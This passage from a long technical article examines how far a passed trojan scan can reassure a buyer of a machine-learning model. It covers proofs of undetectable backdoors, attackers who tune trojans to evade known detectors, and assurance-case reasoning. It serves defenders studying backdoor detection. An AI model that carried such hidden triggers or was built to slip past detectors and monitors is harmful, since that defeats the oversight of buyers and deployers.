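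The formula also implies a limit on how much a better detector can lower the pass ratio. If a is 0.2, reducing m from 5 per cent to zero lowers the ratio only from 0.25 to 0.21. The remaining 0.21 comes entirely from trojans made to pass, which a lower miss rate on ordinary trojans doesn't affect.

### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

The formula assumes that an attacker can make a trojan pass, which has been proved possible for some kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues call a trojan undetectable if every efficient program flags trojaned and honestly trained models almost equally often. A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Almost" means that the difference between the two rates shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows.

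If the two pass rates differ by at most η, the pass ratio is within η / (1 − f) of 1, where f is the false-alarm rate. With η at 0.001 and f at 5 per cent, the ratio is between 0.9989 and 1.0011. The theorems don't give η for a network of a particular size, so we can't use them to calculate the ratio for one real model.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every training procedure there is a trojan that is undetectable if the detector can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Even with the weights, no efficient program can find an input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. This rules out finding the trigger by search, but Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may still be able to tell from the weights that the model contains something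 unusual.

The stronger theorem covers detectors that see all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer that learn from random Fourier features, meaning the first layer's weights stay fixed at random values and only the last layer is trained. The theorem assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard to solve, an assumption also behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A similar result for another type of one-hidden-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption.

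These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They leave open whether these trojans would survive further training, so a buyer who fine-tunes the model might destroy the trojan without detecting it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, trojaned and honestly trained models are close in total variation distance, even with all the weights visible. This distance is the largest possible difference between a test's probability of flagging a trojaned model and its probability of flagging an honestly trained one, so it limits η for every detector, including one with unlimited computing power. The trojan is an unusual kind that gives the attacker pairs of very different inputs that the model maps to unusually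 similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues derive their limit without cryptography. In their setting, an attacker replaces some of the training examples and a standard procedure trains the model. The detector receives the model and some clean examples and must decide whether the training data were poisoned. Half of the models are poisoned, so the probability of error is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate f. If it is one half, the miss rate equals 1 − f, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.

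Their theorem concerns detectors that are given no information about the attack. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even if the detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples. It also holds if poisoned examples mostly look different from clean ones, as long as some overlap is allowed.

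If the number of possible examples |X| is finite, a detector can guarantee an error probability of α only if the training set has at least N examples, where

N = −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·L), with L = ln(1/(2α))

Here β is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures of 10 by 10 pixels if each pixel is black or white. If β is 10 per cent and the error probability is 5 per cent, a training set of such pictures would need more than 500 trillion of them.

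The theorem excludes a guarantee that holds for every allowed combination of clean data and attack. A buyer who knows something about the likely attacks needs a much weaker guarantee, which the theorem does not exclude. The theorem also allows the attack to be different for each detector. In the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, one way of planting a trojan defeats every efficient detector, so an attacker who uses it doesn't need to know which detector the buyer has.

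### When a defender can win

An informed attacker does not always win if the defender has more than the model to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the defender judges a particular input while the model is running:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers yes or no.
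2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the trojaned function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The result depends on which functions the attacker can choose from. One measure of their variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs.

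| Functions | Defender's computing power | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | Only if ε is far below 1 / VC dimension |
| Classes that a program can learn efficiently from examples | Efficient programs only | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, all inputs equally likely | About the time to run one tree | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| All logic circuits of moderate size | Efficient programs only | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

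The defender's wins depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to plant an undetectable trojan. Real attackers usually do choose the trigger. A large enough neural network can compute any logic circuit, so the last row is the most relevant one for an attacker with full control over a large network.

The positive results apply to a monitor that receives the trigger as input, which a scan before deployment does not. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that trojans can be undetectable to a defender who has only the model. The positive results therefore can't make a pass from a scan more reliable, but they give a reason to expect more from monitoring than from scanning.

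In practice, attackers may not need cryptography. Trojans made to evade published detectors have succeeded in a competition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), and in research such as *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019).

### Attackers who never run the detector

Many attackers don't know the detector, such as those who only plant poisoned documents on the web or who released a model before the detector existed. The detector still misses their trojans at rate m, apart from the effect of any accidental differences from the benchmark's trojans.

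This is a good reason to think that a is below 1, but even a small value of a can make a pass from a good detector much less informative. The pass ratio doubles when a reaches m / (1 − m), which is 11 per cent of all trojans for a detector that misses 10 per cent of ordinary trojans, and about 1 per cent for one that misses 1 per cent. To rely on an excellent benchmark score, a buyer therefore has to believe that almost no attackers are informed, which is a much stronger claim than that most are uninformed.

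Informed attackers may also do more damage. Suppose they plant one trojan in ten, and each of theirs does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. With m and f at 5 per cent, a pass cuts the odds of a trojan by 85 per cent but the expected harm by only about 42 per cent.

It is risky to assume that the share of attackers who know the detector will stay low once scanning becomes routine, because attackers have adapted to other defences. Reese and colleagues mention attacks on Gmail's spam filter in which the attackers gradually adapted until their messages got through. Spammers probably adapt more readily than someone who plants a trojan in one supplier's model, because they can quickly see whether a message arrives and easily try again.

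### Secret and randomised detectors

A buyer can try to prevent selection by keeping the detector secret. The attacker then has to guess which detector the buyer uses, and some trojans built to pass will fail. If e is the chance that such a trojan passes the buyer's actual detector, the numerator of the mixture formula becomes a·e + (1 − a)m. With a at 0.5 and m and f at 5 per cent, the pass ratio is 0.55 if e is 1, 0.29 if e is 0.5, and 0.05 if e equals m.

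Secrecy lowers e more when the secret detector differs more from those the attacker can run. The competition described by Mazeika and colleagues scored each set of evasive trojans by the highest AUC that any of three detectors achieved. The winning entry scored 0.493, so none of the three did better than guessing. Keeping secret which of the three was in use would not have helped a buyer detect those trojans.

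A detector can also become less secret with use, because a supplier who sees a buyer reject one model and accept another learns something about it. A buyer who scans a single delivery and doesn't explain the decision reveals little, but a public hub that scans every upload lets anyone with an account test an unlimited number of models against the detector.

Another option is to choose a detector at random for each scan. Suppose the buyer has four detectors, and a trojan built to pass always evades three of them, but the fourth catches it 95 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen detector would miss this trojan 76 per cent of the time. With a at 0.5, the pass ratio is 0.43, not much better than 0.55. Running all four and requiring a pass from each would lower the ratio to about 0.06 at most, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 19 per cent if the detectors' false alarms were independent.

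A buyer who can run every detector should usually do that instead of picking one at random. Random choice mainly saves computing time, and it helps only if the attacker can't make a trojan that passes every detector in the pool. It doesn't help against an undetectable trojan, because the definition of undetectability already covers programs that make random choices and programs the attacker has never seen.

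### Detectors newer than the model

Once a buyer has downloaded a model, its weights no longer change, but detectors keep improving. An attacker can test only against detectors available before release, so the buyer can later rescan the stored model with one the attacker could not have run. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about run-time detection, which in effect lets the defender act again after the attacker has finished.

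The competition gives some evidence that this can work. For its final round, the organisers trained 1,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, half of them with trojans made by one of the most successful evasion entries. On these networks, the three established detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60, while the three best new detectors had AUCs between 0.997 and 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the bell-curve approximation gives a pass ratio of 1 for an AUC of 0.50 and about 0.013 for an AUC of 0.997.

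The competitors were preparing for one kind of evasive trojan, which a buyer usually can't do. A later detector may therefore catch far fewer of the trojans that evaded the earlier one. Suppose it misses 20 per cent of the trojans that passed the first scan, and its false alarms are independent of the first detector's. With a at 0.5 and a base rate of 1 per cent, the probability of a trojan is 0.56 per cent after the first pass and 0.12 per cent after the second. The second pass lowers the probability by a larger factor because the newer detector misses 20 per cent of these trojans, while the first detector missed 52.5 per cent of the trojans it scanned.

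A later scan can't undo harm already done, and the model may have been in use for months by then. Later scanning also fails for models that the supplier can replace. If the buyer installs every update, the attacker can test each new version against the latest public detectors. A model offered only through an online interface can change without the buyer noticing.

### What evasion costs the attacker

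If evasion made a trojan unreliable or expensive, fewer attackers would attempt it, and a would be lower. Experiments so far give little evidence that evasion makes trojans much less reliable. The competition required evasive trojans to work on more than 97 per cent of triggered inputs. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which introduces a detector, an attacker who knew everything about the detector could always evade it with negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. The researchers then extended the detector to resist such attackers. The loss of reliability can therefore be small, but the competition used tiny networks, and the loss may be larger for language models.

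An attacker who can only poison data seems to face a trade-off between making the trojan work and keeping the defender from reconstructing its trigger rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret. When a model could learn the rule for what counts as a trigger, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, the defender could not reconstruct it, but the trojan did not work either.

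Poisoning can only plant a trojan whose rule a defender could reconstruct from examples, though such a trojan may still pass a scan. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or writes to the weights directly. How hard it is to evade a detector therefore depends heavily on the attacker's access.

### Worst cases and frequencies

A theorem that an undetectable trojan exists does not show that anyone has planted one, just as a proof that some burglar could open a lock does not show how many burglars can. By this argument, a buyer should estimate a, how often attackers use such trojans, rather than set it to 1 because of a theorem.

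The reply is correct that the theorems give no value for a. But they do show that if an attacker uses the method in question, the pass ratio for that trojan is 1. The worst case is also more likely here than in a problem without an opponent, because an attacker who can test several trojans will deliberately choose the one the detector handles worst, while a random choice would rarely hit on it. How often the worst case occurs therefore depends on the attackers' skill and motives.

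### Estimating the share of trojans made to pass

The share a is the product of three factors: the share of trojans whose makers know or can run the detector, the share of those makers who try to evade it, and the share of attempts that succeed. If these were 60, 70 and 80 per cent, a would be about 0.34 and the pass ratio 0.39. Experiments can measure only the last factor, by asking skilled testers to plant trojans that pass. The other two depend on who the attackers are and what they can obtain.

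We can't estimate a from a benchmark because its makers choose how each trojan is made. If they included 200 evasive trojans among 1,000, a would be 0.2 in the benchmark, but that would reflect their choice rather than how often attackers make evasive trojans. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, and they leave adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure trojans to future research. TrojAI's miss rates are therefore best read as estimates of m.

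Scanning public models doesn't help much either. Reese and colleagues report that trials of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, but they warn that the absence of known cases doesn't guarantee safety. These scans would have missed trojans that attackers had already tested against the same detectors.

Better evidence would come from trojans that people discovered in some other way, for example by investigating an incident, monitoring a running model or questioning an insider. Investigators could then run the detectors that existed when each model was released. If a share p of the trojans passes, then p = a + (1 − a)m, so

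a = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose 8 of 20 such trojans passed a detector with a miss rate of 5 per cent. The estimate of a would be 37 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 62 per cent. Some of the excess over the 5 per cent miss rate might come from accidental differences between real trojans and the benchmark's. This wouldn't affect the value of a pass, because the pass ratio is p / (1 − f) whatever the cause. Both estimates require the 20 trojans to be typical, but they may not be, because attackers who hide a trojan well from detectors may also hide it well from investigators.

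No such collection exists for trojans planted to do harm, so for now a buyer can only ask how large a could be before a pass stopped being good enough. If R is the acceptable posterior odds divided by the base-rate odds, the limit is

highest a = [R(1 − f) − m] / (1 − m)

For the posterior to be below 0.1 per cent when m and f are 5 per cent, a must be below 28 per cent if the base rate is 0.3 per cent, or below 4.6 per cent if the base rate is 1 per cent. Evidence about the supplier's motive and access is relevant to estimating both a and the base rate.

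## How a scan result can support an assurance argument

An organisation that deploys a model may have to justify the decision to a regulator, a customer or its own board. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. They break a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. A doubt that could overturn any part of the case is called a defeater.

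*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a high standard for such arguments. Developers have to refute every defeater or be confident that the remaining doubt would not change the decision. They also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has of a large language model. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), acknowledges that ordinary assurance cases have worked poorly for machine learning and for security, and a trojan scan involves both.

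### What a pass can be evidence for

A scan result directly supports only the claim that a certain version of a detector, with a certain threshold, passed a certain file. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a claim about "something measured". A buyer needs a claim about "something useful", such as that the model is unlikely to have a trojan, and inferring this from the scan result needs its own justification.

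Their example of how this step can go wrong comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined planes that had returned from missions and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had not returned and so were missing from the data. A detector's test record has a similar gap, because it contains only trojans that researchers knew how to plant.

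The wording of the top claim determines how much the scan has to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish four kinds of claim, which could look like this for a scanned model:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | This model has no trojan | Ruling out every possible trojan |
| Comparative | This model is no more likely to have a trojan than the one it replaces | Comparable evidence about both models |
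| Quantitative | For trojans of a named class and a base rate of at most 1%, the posterior is below 0.2% | Error rates for that class and a defensible base-rate range |
| About confidence | The assessor is 95% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of trojans of that class | Tests, and a judgement about how well they apply |

No scan can support the unconditional claim that a model has no trojan, since some trojans may be undetectable. A scan best suits the quantitative claim, which gives a probability that the model has a trojan, because Bayes' rule connects that probability directly to the detector's error rates. To make this claim, the buyer must also state the class of trojan and the range of base rates, which other people can then challenge.

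### A short case for a downloaded model

Suppose a company wants to use a fine-tuned language model from a public hub to summarise customers' emails. It is worried that the fine-tuning may have planted a trojan that makes the model give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. To test its detector, the company plants trojans of this kind in 120 copies of the model's base model, varying the phrase, the response and the training recipe. It fine-tunes another 120 copies on trusted data. With a threshold chosen beforehand, the detector flags all 120 trojaned copies and 6 of the clean ones. It does not flag the downloaded model.

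The company's top claim is that, for trojans of this class and a base rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the probability that the model has one is below 0.2 per cent. It rests on these claims:

| Supporting claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The deployed file is the file that passed | Matching cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of the file) |
| Between 0.1 and 1% of comparable models have such a trojan | Judgement about the uploader's motive and access |
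| The chance that the detector misses such a trojan is at most 9.75% | 120 detections, with an allowance for doubt about the test |
| A clean model passes about 95% of the time | 114 of 120 clean copies passed |

The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.0975 / 0.95, or about 0.10. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior between 0.01 and 0.10 per cent, so the top claim holds with some margin. But the company still has three unresolved doubts:

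- The uploader may have run the same detector before release. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the top claim fails if more than about 10 per cent of these trojans come from people who made sure they would pass.
- The base model may already have a trojan. All the company's "clean" copies would then have it too, and a detector that uses them for comparison could treat it as normal.
- The model may have a trojan of another class. If 0.3 per cent of comparable models have one that the detector cannot recognise, and 1 per cent have the kind the company tested, the total probability of a trojan after a pass is 0.41 per cent. About three quarters of that comes from the untested class.

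The top claim covers only one class, so the last doubt does not make it false. But because of that doubt, nobody should shorten the claim to "the probability of a trojan is below 0.2 per cent" in a summary for the board.

Under Assurance 2.0, the company can leave a doubt unresolved only if the doubt poses negligible risk or belongs to a group of minor doubts whose combined risk is acceptable. The possibility that the uploader ran the detector is too serious to leave unresolved. The company would have to find out more about the uploader or use a detector that the uploader could not have run.

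### Allowing for doubt about the test

The detector missed none of the planted trojans, but the assurance case uses a miss rate of 9.75 per cent. That figure comes from conservative Bayesian inference, a method that grew out of work on safety-critical software.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a problem in licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software.

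At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement. In the most pessimistic one, the probability of failure is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

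(1 − x)·y + x

Salako and Zhao describe the general method in the same way in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). An assessor considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the most conservative result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that Salako has also applied the method to binary classifiers.

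For a trojan detector, a failure is a miss. If the company is 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent, and assumes the worst otherwise, the expected miss rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or 9.75 per cent. More than half of this comes from doubt about the test:

| Miss rate the company believes in | Doubt 1% | Doubt 5% | Doubt 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 24% |
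| At most 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 21% |
| At most 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20% |

With 5 per cent doubt, a detector that misses one-fiftieth as many trojans in tests has only half the expected miss rate. Reducing the doubt from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the original detector's expected miss rate almost as much.

Real experts' doubts can have a similar effect. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked twelve experts to judge a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. But their average probability of failure was still about one in 100, because their remaining doubt included much higher failure rates.

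The formula assumes that a detector misses every trojan if it falls short of the company's expectation. If the company can defend a worst-case miss rate of 50 per cent instead, the expected miss rate falls to 7.25 per cent. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright mention this kind of refinement but warn that it is harder to defend.

Successful tests can also reduce the bound. Under the formula that Bishop and colleagues derived for failure-free tests, an initial expected miss rate of 9.75 per cent falls to 6.2 per cent after one detected trojan and 5.2 per cent after ten. It falls this quickly because a single detection rules out a miss rate of 100 per cent. It cannot fall below 5 per cent unless the company says more about its beliefs.

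However, this works only if the tests represent what the system will face in use. The company's 120 detections leave little doubt about the miss rate for planted trojans. The company's 5 per cent doubt is about whether a real trojan would resemble the planted ones, and testing the detector on another thousand of the same kind would not reduce it. Detecting trojans that investigators had found in other ways would be much better evidence.

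Averaging the miss rate also assumes that it is unrelated to the base rate. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the uploader is a capable saboteur, who would have a 10 per cent chance of having planted a trojan, and that the detector would miss this trojan. Otherwise, the base rate is about 0.5 per cent and the miss rate is 5 per cent. The overall base rate is still 1 per cent, and the average miss rate across the two kinds of uploader is still 9.75 per cent. But the probability of a trojan after a pass is 0.56 per cent instead of 0.10, because half of the overall base rate comes from the possible saboteur, whose trojan the detector would miss. A cautious case therefore has to consider such combinations as well as a pessimistic value for each number.

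### Whether confidence should be a number

Some engineers think that assurance cases should not include such numbers at all, partly because they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about its seals at low temperatures. Readers also can't tell from a number such as "5 per cent doubt" whether it came from weeks of investigation or from a guess in a meeting.

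Calculations that combine these numbers can be unreliable too. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that all of them could give implausible results. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby repeat, a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85 to 0.01 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent.

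Practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for such calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) studied 19 practitioners. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it found scepticism about whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

The main argument for using numbers is that words can be more ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to a major strategic failure. With numbers, assessors can also see which part of an argument is weakest and whether more evidence is worth gathering. Partly for this reason, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an advanced AI system in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They expected comparisons between arguments to be useful for deployment decisions even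 if the method could not give an absolute probability for the top claim.

In one of their examples, the result depends heavily on the choice of calculation. The claim was that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do this, the developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. The estimates of confidence in these steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Multiplying them gives 22 per cent, while a more cautious formula, which makes no assumption about how the steps are related, gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is right here because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

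They answer the objections by checking the logic and looking for defeaters first, then calculating confidence only for arguments that survive. They would reject the argument with the unreliable hazard list before calculating anything. The company's argument would fail, whatever the pass ratio, if the deployed file's hash did not match the scanned file's.

This order makes sense for a trojan scan, but the result still has to be stated in numbers, because "the model passed" is too vague to support a decision. The company should report the strength of the scan separately from the final probability. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the pass raises the probability that the model is free of the tested class of trojan from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two measures of evidence that give very different values for this change. Keynes's measure, the base-10 logarithm of the new probability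 divided by the old, is only 0.004. Good's measure, the base-10 logarithm of how many times more likely a pass is for a clean model than for a trojaned one, is about 1. Keynes's measure is tiny because the company already thought a trojan unlikely, while Good's depends only on the detector's error rates.

### Several scans of one model

The company could strengthen its case with a second detector. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright compare using more than one line of evidence to using several versions of the same software. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the lines of evidence or the versions fail together.

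Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of trojans and never raise false alarms, so a pass from either has a ratio of 0.1. If their misses are independent, two passes have a ratio of 0.01. If they miss the same models, the ratio stays at 0.1. In between, it depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

ratio of two passes = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

Even a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.028, nearly three times the figure for independent misses, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.055.

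TrojAI's evaluators tested combinations of detectors in the program's first nine rounds. They took the saved outputs of the best detectors in each round and fitted a formula that turned them into a single probability. One version used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops inputs that add little. They fitted the formula to the test models and then tried it on the holdout models. These are the cross-entropies, where lower is better:

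| Round | Combination, test models | Combination, holdout models | Best single detector, holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| August 2020 | 0.267 | 0.716 | 0.383 |
| December 2020 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.293 |
| February 2021 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.318 |
| March 2021 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.241 |
| April 2021 | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
| May 2021 | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.322 |
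| September 2021 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.399 |
| January 2022 | 0.330 | 0.487 | 0.391 |

The combination beat the best single detector on the holdout models in five of the nine rounds. In August 2020 it did slightly worse than answering 0.5 for every model. A more flexible formula, support vector regression, was even less stable. Its cross-entropy changed by 60 per cent on average between the test and holdout models, compared with 51 per cent for LASSO and 14 per cent for the best single detectors. The evaluators concluded that the combinations had probably overfitted and that single detectors were more reliable at the time.

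A second experiment was more encouraging. For two of the rounds, the evaluators combined detectors with random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees:

| Detectors in the forest | December 2020, holdout models | April 2021, holdout models |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| One team's detectors only | 0.233 to 0.380 | 0.280 to 0.329 |

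The selections, five of 17 detectors in December 2020 and four of seven in April 2021, did almost as well as the full sets. Both did better than any forest built from one team's detectors. Different teams' detectors therefore seem to provide different information, and a few varied detectors can be nearly as good as many. The April result is also much better than LASSO's 0.343 on the same holdout models, so how the detectors are combined matters too.

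None of these experiments gives a pass ratio for two detectors. The evaluators did report the average correlation between detectors' outputs, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 depending on the round and the set of models. They took this as a sign that some detectors made similar errors, but accurate detectors also agree on most models because both are right. On a set that is half trojaned, two flag-or-pass detectors that are each right 95 per cent of the time and make errors independently would have a correlation of 0.81. To learn whether two detectors miss the same trojaned models, testers have to count the trojaned models that both pass.

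The company can measure the detectors' combined miss rate on its 120 trojaned models. If none of them gets past both detectors, the combined miss rate is below about 2.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But this result would apply only to trojans like the planted ones. Both detectors could still miss a trojan with an unfamiliar kind of trigger, or one that an attacker had tested against both.

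Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to account for doubt about whether two methods are independent, but it can be too pessimistic. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim about software, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. They then multiply the resulting 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent confidence that the methods are different enough, which gives about 89.5 per cent. This is less than testing gave by itself, although the second method found nothing wrong. If the methods overlap completely, the assessor can still rely on the 95 per cent from testing, and including this fallback gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

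### Evidence that does not come from a scan

Other safeguards belong in different parts of the argument, because they affect different quantities:

| Evidence | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed record of who built the model | The base rate | Whether that builder was honest |
| Controlled training on trusted data | The base rate, by removing some opportunities to plant a trojan | Whether the base model already had one |
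| A scan | The posterior, through its likelihood ratio | Trojans that the detector can't recognise |
| Monitoring while the model runs | The expected loss if there is a trojan | Whether there is a trojan |

If the company lowers its highest plausible base rate from 1 to 0.2 per cent because of a signed record, the highest posterior probability of a trojan after a pass falls from 0.10 to 0.02 per cent. But if the company trusts the builder mainly because the builder scans every model with the same detector, the company's own scan adds much less, and giving it full weight would count the same evidence twice.

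In controlled training, the company does the fine-tuning itself. This removes the fine-tuner and the uploader as possible attackers, but a trojan in the base model could survive the fine-tuning. Ordinary safety training may not remove it either. Microsoft cites Anthropic's finding that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove trojans. The company needs a separate claim that the file contains no malicious code.

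A monitor has to stop attacks through trojans that the scan missed, and these may be harder to stop than the average attack. If the monitor stops 70 per cent of attacks in general but only 40 per cent of these, the case should use 40 per cent. The multiplication in the cyberattack example follows the same reasoning, since each estimate there assumed that the earlier steps had already happened.

### The decision to accept or reject

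Even a well-supported posterior doesn't settle whether to use the model. Let p be the posterior, L the expected loss if the model has a trojan, and R the cost of rejecting the model, for example the work of finding and testing another one. A buyer who wants to minimise expected cost should accept the model if

p × L < R

L should include harm to other people and allow for the chance that the trigger never appears or that a monitor stops the attack.

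The same posterior can justify opposite decisions. Suppose p is 0.10 per cent and rejecting the model would cost $5,000:

| Use of the model | Loss if it has a trojan | Expected loss | Decision | Highest acceptable posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising emails | $200,000 | $200 | Accept | 2.5% |
| Writing code for a payment system | $20 million | $20,000 | Reject | 0.025% |

A monitor could change the second decision. If it prevented 80 per cent of the loss from trojans that passed the scan, the expected loss would fall to $4,000, and accepting the model would be cheaper as long as the monitor cost less than $1,000.

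The rule also assumes that rejecting the model removes the risk. The buyer will usually replace it with another model, which may have a trojan too. If the replacement's posterior is q, the buyer should compare (p − q) × L with R. If q is 0.08 per cent, keeping the original adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, or $4,000 for the payment system. Keeping it would then be the better choice, although both models might be too risky for the job. The buyer could also use no model.

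The company's posterior ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 per cent. For summarising emails, the decision is the same throughout the range. For the payment system, if rejection removes the risk, the company should accept the model at the lower end and reject it at the upper end. With a pass ratio of about 0.10, the decision changes at a base rate of 0.24 per cent. The company therefore needs enough information about the uploader to judge whether the base rate is above or below that figure.
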